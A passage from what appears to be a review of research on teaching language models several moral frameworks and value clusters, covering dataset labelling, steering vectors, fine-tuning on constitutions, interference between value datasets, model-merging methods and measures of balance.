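Takeshita and colleagues, who built their three framework models from ETHICS, admit that the crowdworkers who labelled it were not specialists in ethics and did not apply the theories when choosing labels. The mismatch between the labels and the theories is clearest in the utilitarian part, where the labels reflect only the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected.

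Here is an invented pair in the style of that part. In the first version, the narrator finds £200 in an envelope at a bus stop and buys a winter coat. In the second, the narrator gives up a lunch hour to return the money. Suppose the money was a pensioner's rent and the effects on well-being are as follows.

| Version | Narrator | Pensioner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the coat | +3 | −10 | −7 |
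| Returns the money | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The label would favour the coat because that version is more pleasant for the narrator, whereas a utilitarian would favour returning the money. A model could get every such item right by considering only the narrator's pleasure, even if it approved of any theft that the thief enjoyed. It would lose marks for taking the pensioner into account.

The labels still have some use, since a utilitarian has to know how experiences feel to the people who have them. In principle, an engineer could score the outcome for each person affected and add up the scores. But a utilitarian sum requires that a gain of 3 for one person offset a loss of 3 for another, and the model's scale doesn't guarantee this because it comes only from comparisons.

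The deontology and virtue parts have a different problem. People of any moral outlook can often agree on the labels. If someone asks you to water their plants and you refuse because the plants are plastic, a utilitarian will find the excuse as reasonable as a deontologist does. Similarly, anyone who knows the word "courageous" can say whether a character in a scene is courageous. Virtue ethicists also explain right action in terms of such traits, but the labels don't test that claim. A high score shows that a model understands excuses and character words, which it can do without having any particular moral framework.

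### Steering a model towards one framework

Weak labels might matter less if language models had already learned, from the philosophy in their original training text, to tell the frameworks apart. Xu and Sun (2026) looked for this distinction inside three open models in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to those numbers while the model writes, to change its behaviour.

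To make a vector for Kantian deontology, Xu and Sun gave a model moral situations with two instructions, one to decide and give reasons, and the other to apply Kantian deontology, with a definition. The vector's direction was the average difference between the model's activations at layer 20 under the two instructions. They made a vector for act utilitarianism in the same way and tried both on new situations. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework.

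Researchers usually check a steering vector by comparing its effect with no steering or with a random vector. That can't show whether a Kantian vector makes answers more Kantian or just more moralistic. Xu and Sun therefore compared each vector with its rival, using

½[(K(v_K) − K(v_U)) + (U(v_U) − U(v_K))],

where v_K and v_U are the two vectors, and K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores of the answers they produce. The result is 0 if the vectors have the same effect and 1 if they separate the frameworks completely. Xu and Sun chose 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful difference.

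The table gives results for 32 situations. The first column of figures shows the results of applying the same formula to answers from models that were simply told which framework to use.

| Model | Naming the framework in the prompt | Adding a steering vector | Pairs of steered answers that were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 33% |

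The two vectors were nearly interchangeable because they pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine averaged between 0.85 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the part that distinguishes them makes up (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length, which is 5% to 8% here. The part they shared closely resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

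The method can separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. Xu and Sun's vectors for these tones scored between 0.22 and 0.28 at twice their natural strength, while their framework vectors scored between 0.05 and 0.14 at the same relative strength. In the model that reached 0.14, both framework vectors lowered the utilitarian score, one more than the other, and the writing got worse.

Naming the framework in the prompt separated the models' answers almost completely, so these results don't mean that the models can't tell deontology from utilitarianism. A vector made by comparing "apply deontology" with a neutral request mostly captures the request to apply a framework. When Xu and Sun used only the difference between the frameworks and increased its strength, they recovered between 25% and 40% of the effect of prompting without seriously damaging the text.

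Fine-tuning on the deontological items in ETHICS may similarly teach a model mostly to sound moral. This is a conjecture, because Xu and Sun did not test fine-tuning, but a researcher could apply their control by comparing the model trained on deontology with one trained on utilitarianism, as well as with the original.

The three models are small, and no person scored the answers. A second language model judged the main results the same way as the first, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34. The scores also measure the reasons in an answer rather than the verdict. In one situation, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo chose to follow the policy whether it was unsteered, steered with either vector or given a Kantian instruction. Its unsteered answer, which mentioned fairness, due process and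 harm to an innocent student, scored 0.83 for both frameworks.

### Models trained on four constitutions

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did use fine-tuning, and found much clearer differences between frameworks. They began with Mistral-7B, which they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions of ten principles each. Three represented consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth described a subordinate assistant that leaves ultimate goals to humans, and drew on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave".

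For each constitution, a larger model used its principles to criticise and rewrite Mistral's answers to harmful requests. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They then showed each copy 360 statements about ethics and asked whether it would say them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply agreed with the relevant outlook. About half the statements contradicted that outlook, so that a model couldn't do well by agreeing with everything.

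The table shows how often each copy agreed with each outlook.

| Outlook | Before training | Consequentialist | Deontological | Virtue | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 61% | 82% | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| Deontology | 63% | 13% | 63% | 69% | 30% |
| Virtue ethics | 93% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 42% |
| Deference to authority | 57% | 43% | 53% | 45% | 33% |

By Xu and Sun's formula, the consequentialist and deontological copies differ by an average of 58 percentage points (66 on utilitarianism and 50 on deontology). The training examples contained only requests for help and refusals to do harm, so the views had spread well beyond the situations in the data. Other copies trained only on requests involving harassment differed by almost as much, about 57 points. Training only on requests involving illegal acts reduced the difference to about 27 points.

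The evidence for the other two outlooks is weak. The original model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time, and training on the virtue constitution lowered this slightly. The subordinate copy became less likely to agree with deference, mostly because it hedged. Even the deontological copy agreed with deontology no more often than the original did, and it stood out because it had come to disagree with utilitarianism.

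Claude's decisions as judge also make it less clear what the percentages mean. One consequentialist copy said yes to developing courage and wisdom because this leads to good outcomes, and Claude recorded that the copy did not agree with virtue ethics. A subordinate copy said yes to a statement about duties that hold whatever the consequences, explaining that it carries out the duties assigned to it. Claude counted this as agreement with deontology, although Kant did not mean by duty doing whatever you are told.

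The two studies measure different things, although their results look contradictory. Xu and Sun added a vector to a model whose weights stayed fixed, and scored the reasoning in its answers to dilemmas. Del Pinal and colleagues changed the weights and scored agreement with general statements. Both found that small models can express recognisably different theories, after a prompt in Xu and Sun's study and after training in Del Pinal and colleagues'. Both also found a large shared effect, which in the constitutional study was greater safety. The original model gave harmful answers to 92% of a set of dangerous requests, while the four copies did so for 4% to 16%.

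Neither study shows that a model reaches the verdict its framework requires when the frameworks conflict. In the constitutional study, the rewritten answers gave different reasons for refusing. For example, when the question was how to ruin a colleague's reputation, the consequentialist answer cited bad outcomes and the deontological answer cited duty. A copy of the model could learn those reasons and still decide hard cases exactly as the other copies do.

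### Clusters based on how people judge

Philosophical theories may be the wrong way to divide up moral judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) started from individual raters instead. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. The team trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. For example, it gave a 92% probability that someone who believes strongly in individual liberty would call refusing a vaccine moral, and a 94% probability that someone who puts the collective good first would call it immoral.

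The team formed clusters by searching 100 profiles for the two, four or eight that together best predicted everyone's ratings, then assigning each person to whichever of these best fitted their known ratings. On a dataset about toxic language, two clusters predicted new ratings better than grouping people by country. Four clusters did better than grouping by religiosity for hate speech, and better than grouping by political ideology for opinion surveys. Each comparison used no more clusters than demographic groups.

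The comparison favours the profiles because the team used some of each person's ratings to choose their cluster, whereas a demographic group is based only on a fact about the person. Using the ratings is an advantage in practice if they are available, but it doesn't show that demographics are unimportant. In the opinion surveys, the clusters largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives. In the toxicity data, they cut across all the demographic groups and differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated.

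None of those three datasets is about moral dilemmas. The team also clustered ValuePrism, which contains moral judgements but no demographic information, and a few clusters captured much less of the variation there. The "raters" in that test were values such as honesty rather than people, and their labels came from GPT-4. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that thousands of moral considerations will fall neatly into three or five groups.

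*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) clusters situations instead of people. In the study, 101 participants blamed, supported or stayed neutral about actions in 300 scenarios, which covered six kinds of action, such as stealing and euthanasia. The system, COMETH, groups scenarios about the same action that drew a similar spread of judgements, then looks for features that the scenarios in each cluster share, such as an armed attacker. It matched the most common human judgement about 60% of the time, against about 30% for language models asked directly. The models were an easy baseline to beat, since random guessing among three answers would get about a third right. These clusters show how judgements of an action change with the circumstances, but not whether a deontologist and a utilitarian would disagree about it.

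### Whose feedback trains the model

If clusters of people differ in ways that matter, a model should behave differently depending on whose judgements it learns from. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The responses were all about gender, and many were deliberately unpleasant.

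People who rated the same response disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of rating a response as more emotionally aware were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black than for White participants.

The team then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These differences are statistically significant but small. The last two may seem odd, since conservative and Black participants had rated the responses as more emotionally aware. Perhaps ratings from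 a group that is easier to satisfy give a model less information about what to improve.

It is also hard to call any of these models better. GPT-4o-mini scored all the final answers, and two human experts agreed with it 85% of the time on a sample of 50. The study shows that groups have different standards of toxicity, but then measures every model by one standard. A model trained on men's ratings may score worse even if it serves those men well.

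Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and compared the results with the untrained models. They found that how they handled disagreement between raters mattered more than which group of raters they chose.

| How the team handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each response | 0.229 |
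| Used the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information that majority voting throws away. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one rating per response. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority is 1, and the third person has no influence. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the third person's rating changes the label. The benefit seems to come from letting minority ratings affect the label, even if the training data no longer show that anyone disagreed.

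Differences in dataset size may explain part of the pattern. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the responses, so the last version was much smaller than the others. Three raters using a five-point scale will also often fail to reach a majority.

Coarser ratings also made the training less effective. When the team removed neutral ratings and merged the rest into two values, the reduction fell from 0.242 to 0.198. Zeng and Mai converted UniMoral's ratings in the same way and may have lost useful information.

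The experiment shows that the choice of annotators affects the resulting model, which supports one part of the criticism of Delphi's sources. But it concerns toxicity and emotional awareness, so it doesn't show that the groups hold different moral frameworks. It also doesn't show that one model could represent them all, because each group trained its own copy of a model.

### Cases on which the frameworks disagree

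A better test would use cases on which experts expect the frameworks to give opposite verdicts. Suppose Ruth promised her dying uncle that she would give his savings to his orchid society. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the money could instead pay for sight-saving operations for 200 people. Several specialists in utilitarianism and several in deontology would each say what their theory requires. The case would enter the dataset only if the specialists in each theory agreed among themselves and the two groups reached opposite verdicts.

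Cases on which two frameworks give opposite verdicts would test whether a model responds to the framework it is given. A model that ignored the framework's name would give the same verdict under both, so it would get exactly one right for each case. Researchers could therefore report how often a model gets both right. They would also need to reword the cases and keep each theory's usual vocabulary out of them, so that a model couldn't rely on style.

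UniMoral already covers several frameworks per scenario, but its annotators did not apply a theory as a specialist would. Philosophers could start by relabelling the 171 dilemmas in An and Du's dataset on which Claude's verdicts diverged.

Some cases would drop out because specialists in the same theory disagree. A rule utilitarian, who judges acts by rules that would have good results if people generally followed them, might tell Ruth to keep her promise. If most cases dropped out for this reason, "utilitarianism" would be too broad a cluster, and engineers would have to train on narrower theories.

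Expert labels can't validate clusters of people, because philosophers have no authority over what conservatives or Spanish speakers think. The test for those clusters is whether a model predicts new judgements by group members on questions where the group differs from others.

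## Whether one model can hold several value clusters

Training a model on one value cluster can worsen its performance on another, even when the datasets are well labelled. This is called interference, and it happens because the model uses the same weights for every cluster. For each item, the training program calculates a gradient, which has one number per weight and points in the direction that increases the error fastest. The program then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A step that reduces the error on one dataset can increase it on another.

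### Interference in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and judges only lies. It scores a lie w₁ + w₂ if the lie spares someone's feelings and w₁ otherwise, and a positive score means the lie is acceptable. A lie that spares a friend's feelings about a haircut is labelled +1 in a dataset about manners, and a lie told for money is labelled −1 in a dataset about duties. The error on each item is the squared difference between its score and its label, which is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² for the haircut lie and (w₁ + 1)² for the lie told for money.

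When both weights are 0, the gradients are (−2, −2) for manners and (2, 0) for duties. Their dot product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is −4. A negative dot product means that the gradients point in partly opposite directions. Here, the manners item pushes w₁ up and the duties item pushes it down. The table shows the weights after training until the error stops falling.

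| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Error on manners | Error on duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Manners only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Manners, then duties | −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Both together | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training on manners alone makes the model approve of lying for money. Training on duties afterwards corrects this, but the model then condemns the lie about the haircut. This effect is known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on both together fits both items exactly, because w₁ can represent lies in general and w₂ the exception. One model could fit both datasets even though their gradients conflicted at the start.

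Now suppose the duties dataset also condemns the lie about the haircut. The two gradients for that lie are (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They are opposite, and no weights satisfy both labels. The best compromise is a score of 0, which matches neither label. One solution is to name the standard in the input. If w₂ counts only when the prompt asks about manners, the errors are the same as in the table, and weights of −1 and 2 again give both answers.

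### Three causes of interference

Datasets can pull against each other because of real moral conflict, as over the haircut, but also because they use different label conventions. For example, merging the commonsense part of ETHICS with other datasets without flipping its labels produces opposed gradients even if the annotators agree about every case.

The third cause is a difference in the kind of text. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) give the example of the word "taxes", which may be associated with authority in a libertarian blog and with community in a socialist one. A model that has learned the word from one blog will misinterpret it in the other.

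Engineers can't identify the cause from the gradients alone, but each cause needs a different remedy. They can fix a mismatch in conventions by rewriting labels, without compromising any moral view. If the datasets differ in their text, the remedy is to train on more kinds of text, since one set of weights can often suit them all. Neither step removes a real conflict between moral standards, for which the model needs either a compromise or information about which standard to apply.

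### Forgetting in moral classifiers

Liscio and colleagues measured forgetting with BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained it to detect moral foundations in 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, a US election and Hurricane Sandy. They treated each topic in turn as new data arriving after the other six. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with rare and common labels weighted equally.

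| Training | Six earlier topics | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Six earlier topics only | 66.1 | 45.1 |
| New topic only | 30.7 | 46.7 |
| Six earlier topics, then the new one | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| All seven together | 66.2 | 53.3 |

The pattern resembles that of the two-weight model. Training on the new topic last lowered the score on the old topics by 11 points, while training on all topics together did not lower it and lowered the score on the new topic by less than a point. The largest drop on the old topics, from 66.4 to 41.9, occurred when the new topic was a collection of hate speech in which 84% of the tweets had no moral label.

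Even a small model could therefore hold seven moral domains if it learned them together. But the labels record which moral concern a tweet expresses, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about who is right. All seven topics used the same labelling scheme, so the experiment isolates the effect of different text and provides little evidence about moral conflict.

### Making different sources look alike

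Merging becomes harder when the datasets come from different research teams. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) combined tweets about Covid, tweets by members of the US Congress and passages from news articles, all labelled with moral foundations. The paper tested BERT on most of the tweets that Liscio and colleagues had used. BERT scored 0.35 after training on the Covid and Congress tweets. Adding the news passages lowered the score to 0.31, although they made up most of the data.

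The remedy is domain-adversarial training. BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, which one classifier uses to predict the moral foundations and another uses to predict which dataset the text came from. Training adjusts BERT to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate, so that the numbers keep the text's moral content but lose the traces of its source. Another term in the training objective keeps BERT from erasing too much. Guo and colleagues also gave errors on rare labels more weight, multiplying the loss on each positive example by the ratio of texts without the label to texts with it.

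With all three sources, the adversary alone raised the score from 0.31 to 0.33, and adding the weights raised it to 0.43, so most of the gain came from correcting the imbalance between labels. But the weights also made the model overuse at least one label in a test where it learned only from Covid tweets and then labelled 370 tweets from Congress. Without the weights, it scored zero on six of the ten labels. With them, it scored above zero on all ten, but it found 35 of the 36 tweets about authority only by applying that label to roughly 290 tweets.

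If the sources really disagreed, hiding the source would be a mistake, because it would be the only information about which standard applies. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving the moral classifier the dataset's name as a separate input. This is the same method as naming the standard in the two-weight model, but they did not test it on conflicting moral verdicts.

### Keeping value vectors independent

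Recent work on interference mostly studies the qualities of a chat assistant, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than moral frameworks. The usual method is to train a separate copy of a model for each value and then merge the copies. Subtracting the original model's weights from a trained copy's weights gives a value vector, and adding a weighted sum of these vectors to the original weights gives the merged model.

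In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest that merging works badly because the vectors depend on one another. They train a vector for helpfulness, then train one for harmlessness with a penalty for any statistical dependence on the first, including dependence that a simple correlation would miss. They also let each vector's weight vary separately between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary merging makes the weights sum to 1. They create many such mixtures and keep the ones that no other mixture beats on every value.

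They tested the method on LLaMA2-7B with about 160,000 response pairs from Anthropic, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful response. Reward models scored the answers from ordinary merging at −0.14 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. The penalty alone raised these scores to 1.56 and 0.52, and the full method raised them to 1.66 and 0.61.

The improvement is large, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Xu and colleagues define interference as the average dot product of the two values' gradients, and treat a large result as strong interference. But in the two-weight model, conflict gave a dot product of −4, and a large positive one would have meant that the datasets agreed. Even multiplying the strength of the penalty by 50 made little difference.

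### Dropping the samples on which values disagree

A few months later, a team with the same two lead researchers tried nearly the opposite in *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They train value vectors to be similar instead of independent by removing the data that make the vectors diverge.

For each pair of responses, a reward model for each value scores both, and the gap g is the preferred response's score minus the other's, in standard deviations. The consistency of a pair across n values is

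(g₁ + … + gₙ) / (√n × √(g₁² + … + gₙ²)).

If the preferred response is better by 1 on both of two values, the consistency is 1. Gaps of 2 and 0.5 give 0.86, and gaps of 2 and −1, where the values disagree, give 0.32. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first two pairs and drops the third. With two values, this threshold removes almost every pair on which the values favour different responses.

| Training on the Anthropic data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
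|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| The last two models merged | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness only, filtered | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness only, filtered | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| The two filtered models merged | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The second and third rows show strong interference, since each value improved at the other's expense. Filtering removed most of this interference before any merging. A model trained on the filtered helpfulness data was already better than the original model on both values. The comparison does not include a model trained on both filtered datasets at once, which would show whether the separate copies were needed.

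Another of the team's tests, which added honesty, gives some support to joint training. One model trained on all three unfiltered datasets together scored 1.78 for helpfulness, 0.46 for harmlessness and 2.04 for honesty. Ordinary merging of three separate models scored lower on every value, at 1.28, −1.38 and 0.68. VC-Soup scored 2.62, 0.11 and 4.44, beating the jointly trained model on helpfulness and honesty but not on harmlessness. Xu and colleagues suspect that joint training sometimes exploits quirks of the reward models, because comparisons by GPT-4 of the two methods on pairs of values favoured VC-Soup's answers.

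The samples that VC-Soup drops are the most important ones for moral judgement. The same rule would discard all 171 dilemmas in An and Du's set on which Claude's verdicts diverged. A model trained on the rest could give acceptable answers to easy questions without ever having seen a case where the frameworks diverge. Xu and colleagues also report that a stricter threshold improves the merged models but narrows the range of trade-offs they can offer.

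The loss matters less for an assistant because one answer can often be both helpful and harmless. Asked how to get away with robbing a neighbour, the VC-Soup model wrote that this would be a crime and suggested talking to the neighbour or seeking legal advice. No such answer exists for Ruth, who must either keep her promise to her uncle or pay for the operations. The consistency score still carries over to moral frameworks. Engineers could use it to find the contested cases and then train on them with the framework named, instead of discarding them.

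### Training specialists and joining them

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, use a four-stage method that keeps the values separate for most of the training and combines them at the end. Their data consist of response pairs rated separately for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness.

1. Assign each pair to the value on which the two responses differ most, and balance the four groups, which leaves about 22,000 pairs.
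2. Train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each value while the main model stays fixed.
3. Merge the four adapters weight by weight, giving more influence to an adapter where its change points in the direction that improves its own value.
4. Train the merged adapter on the preference data again, while keeping its answers close to the average of the four specialists.

The table shows averages over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model.

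| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 41.2 |
| Ordinary preference training | 42.3 |
| MAPES with one adapter instead of four | 46.0 |
| Plain average of the four adapters, no further training | 46.4 |
| MAPES without the last stage | 35.7 |
| Full MAPES | 49.0 |

The three-point gap between one adapter and four is the most direct evidence here for separate parts. It is less reliable than it looks, because about two fifths of it comes from a helpfulness test whose percentages are consistent with only 59 questions. On a test of that size, the difference is seven answers.

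The merging rule also did badly without the last stage, leaving the model worse than before any training and more than ten points behind a plain average of the same adapters. The method worked because of the last stage, in which one set of weights learns all four values together.

The four values also did not conflict much. Kim and Lee measured their gradients in the original model and found an average cosine of 0.51, so the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions. At least one of the four had a different sign from the others on about 71% of the weights examined, compared with the 87.5% expected if the signs were random. Kim and Lee point out that some change to the weights would improve all four values at once. Harmlessness, which they never trained for, rose from 37.0 to 58.0. Utilitarian and deontological verdicts on contested cases would be a much harder test.

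### Looking for values inside the model

If each value had its own place in a model, engineers could adjust one value without changing the others. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such places in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*. They searched among the attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one word to another. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to predict whether a response was, for example, honest. In Qwen3-8B, the classifiers for fewer than 3% of heads were more than 80% accurate for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence.

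They then silenced the 15% of heads that were most informative about a value and compared this with silencing the same number at random. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the honesty heads cut the share of honest answers from 68% to 21%, while silencing random heads cut it to 57%. But on one set of harmful requests, silencing random heads had the larger effect. It cut Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe answers from 59% to 24%, while silencing the harmlessness heads cut it to 34%.

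Silencing the attention heads for any one of harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also damaged the other two, which Ma and colleagues attribute to substantial sharing of heads. Yet their mathematical argument that engineers can strengthen several values together assumes that few heads are shared.

Strengthening all the values at once gave mixed results. On one set of 200 questions, Qwen3-8B's honest answers rose from 68% to 70% and its helpful ones from 64% to 66%, while its harmless ones fell from 66% to 60%. Each gain is four questions, and the loss is twelve.

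Researchers could run the same search for moral frameworks, but they would need Xu and Sun's control to check that a deontology head distinguishes deontological reasoning from utilitarian reasoning, not just from ordinary text.

### Training towards one framework

An and Du trained models on moral frameworks. They used the dilemmas on which Claude's three verdicts diverged, 119 for training and 50 for testing. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each dilemma, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer gained 3 points for choosing the action Claude had chosen under the target framework and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could gain up to 2 more for using the framework's vocabulary.

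| Target of training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training towards virtue ethics never improved on the starting score. The experiment could hardly have produced any other result in the utilitarian row, so that row is weak evidence of severe interference, even though one framework appears to displace the other two.

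An and Du calculate each score as exp(s/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression for all three frameworks, where s is the model's rate of agreement with a framework and τ is a constant. The scores always sum to 1, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. The formula also exaggerates differences when τ is small. If τ were 0.2, agreement rates of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20 would become scores of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96% of the dilemmas.

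The dilemmas also make it impossible for a model to agree with every framework. Each offers two actions, and the frameworks disagree about which is right, so a model that always makes the utilitarian choice must go against at least one other framework every time. The test prompt named no framework, so An and Du measured what the model chooses by default and didn't ask the utilitarian copy to reason as a deontologist. They trained a separate copy for each framework to avoid interference, so no single model was trained on all three.

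The results do show specialisation. Training on a little over a hundred dilemmas was enough to change a small model's default choices on dilemmas it hadn't seen. The change was less stable for deontology, where the score peaked halfway through training and then declined. The table gives each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point during training.

### What one-sided training takes away

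A separate question is whether a specialised model can still adopt another view when asked. General language models start with a good deal of moral knowledge. *MoVa* (2025) found that a prompted general model can identify moral values in text better than classifiers fine-tuned for the purpose, so further training may damage the model's existing ability to make moral distinctions.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. Each question describes an everyday decision with one action for each side. The team trained 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one for each side of each dimension. They held back some questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

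During training, the copies soon came to choose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. They also became harder to steer. Before training, the models usually followed an instruction to answer from either side. By the end, the Llama copies could almost never follow both instructions on the same question, and chose the trained side whichever instruction they were given.

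A standard formula for training with rewards helps to explain the collapse. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its original behaviour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward, perhaps because a slight majority of annotators preferred it. The model then gives that answer 73% of the time if β is 10, and more than 99% of the time if β is 50. Training on rewards can therefore suppress a minority view more than training on the pooled labels in the white lie example, which left that view a probability of 10%.

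The team then tested whether steering failed because the copies could no longer identify the answer the other side calls for, or because they could identify it but didn't give it. The test showed the copies a description of one side and asked which action matched it. Their ability to pick the matching action declined almost in step with steering, so most failures occurred because the copies could no longer identify the right answer for that side.

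A small amount of extra training on these matching questions, for both sides, restored matching and steering in the Llama copies from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The copies largely kept their trained default, a strong preference for one side, but could answer from the other on request. Dierking and colleagues note that the matching and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format. Even so, this is good evidence that one set of weights can hold two opposed value clusters, at least for questions with two given answers.

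The team also proposes a way to prevent the default from collapsing. Developers choose a target mix of views, and training penalises the model for departing from it. Each view's resulting share is proportional to p^(1−α) × q^α, where p is its share under ordinary reward training, q is its target share, and α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. For example, if ordinary training would give two views shares of 99% and 1%, an even target split with an α of 0.5 would change them to 91% and 9%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target on one dimension while rewards pushed the model to one side of another dimension. The team has not yet tested whether the method preserves steering.

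### An experiment to compare shared and separate weights

None of these studies compares shared with separate weights on moral frameworks that lead to opposite judgements. Kim and Lee come closest, but the values they used are compatible. Zeng and Mai varied only how much moral data a model received, and Modular Pluralism used whole separate models for its communities.

A decisive experiment would use cases like Ruth's, on which specialists in utilitarianism and deontology have reached opposite verdicts. From the same starting model, and with the same items and number of training steps, researchers would train three versions:

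- one shared adapter, with no framework named in the items
- one shared adapter, with the framework named in every item
- a separate adapter for each framework, with the name deciding which one to use.

The shared adapters should have as many weights as the separate ones combined, since otherwise the effect of a size difference could be mistaken for interference. Each version would need several runs with the items in different orders. The comparison would measure how often each version gives the right verdict under both frameworks for the same new case.

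The first version can't get both right, so it only shows what pooling does to the default. The important comparison is between the other two. If the shared adapter with named frameworks did as well as the separate adapters, engineers could keep a single model and focus on labelling each item with the standard it follows.

If the separate adapters did better, the next step would be to repeat the comparison with larger models. A gap that shrank with size would suggest that the small model had lacked the capacity for both frameworks. If the gap stayed, the researchers could convert all the labels to one convention and reword all the items in one style. Any advantage that remained would come from the moral conflict, and would justify keeping a separate adapter for each framework.

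## How balance across value clusters is measured

"Balance" has at least four meanings, and each needs its own measure. One measure is how often a model gives the right verdict under both frameworks. A model could score perfectly on this and still base almost everything it tells its users on a single framework.

| Meaning | Measure | Value at perfect balance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Mean score, (s₁ + … + s_K)/K, and worst score, min(s₁, …, s_K) | The two are equal |
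| Equal influence | For each cluster k, the share of cases where V(x) ≠ V₋ₖ(x) | The same for every cluster |
| Match with a population | Jensen–Shannon divergence, H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) | 0 |
| Coverage of the relevant values | Relevant values named ÷ all relevant values, or the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n | 1 |

Here, sₖ is the model's score on cluster k, and K is the number of clusters. V(x) is the model's verdict on case x, and V₋ₖ(x) is its verdict with cluster k removed. P and Q are the distributions of the model's answers and people's answers across the options, and H is entropy. In the last row, pᵢ is value i's share of all mentions, and n is the number of values.

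These aims can conflict. Suppose 90% of a population judges a case by one value cluster and 10% by another, and the two clusters give opposite verdicts. A model that matches the population gives the majority's verdict nine times in ten. Equal influence would require a rate closer to five in ten, and full coverage would require every reply to mention both views.

### Equal accuracy

Zeng and Mai trained a model to judge scenarios by a named type of ethics, and its results show how an average score can hide poor performance on one cluster.

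| Cluster | Test items | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2,087 | 0.7946 | 0.8866 |
| Deontology | 2,725 | 0.9212 | 0.9748 |
| Justice | 3,269 | 0.8773 | 0.9539 |
| Utilitarianism | 4,122 | 0.9168 | 0.9734 |
| Virtue | 4,237 | 0.9738 | 0.9169 |
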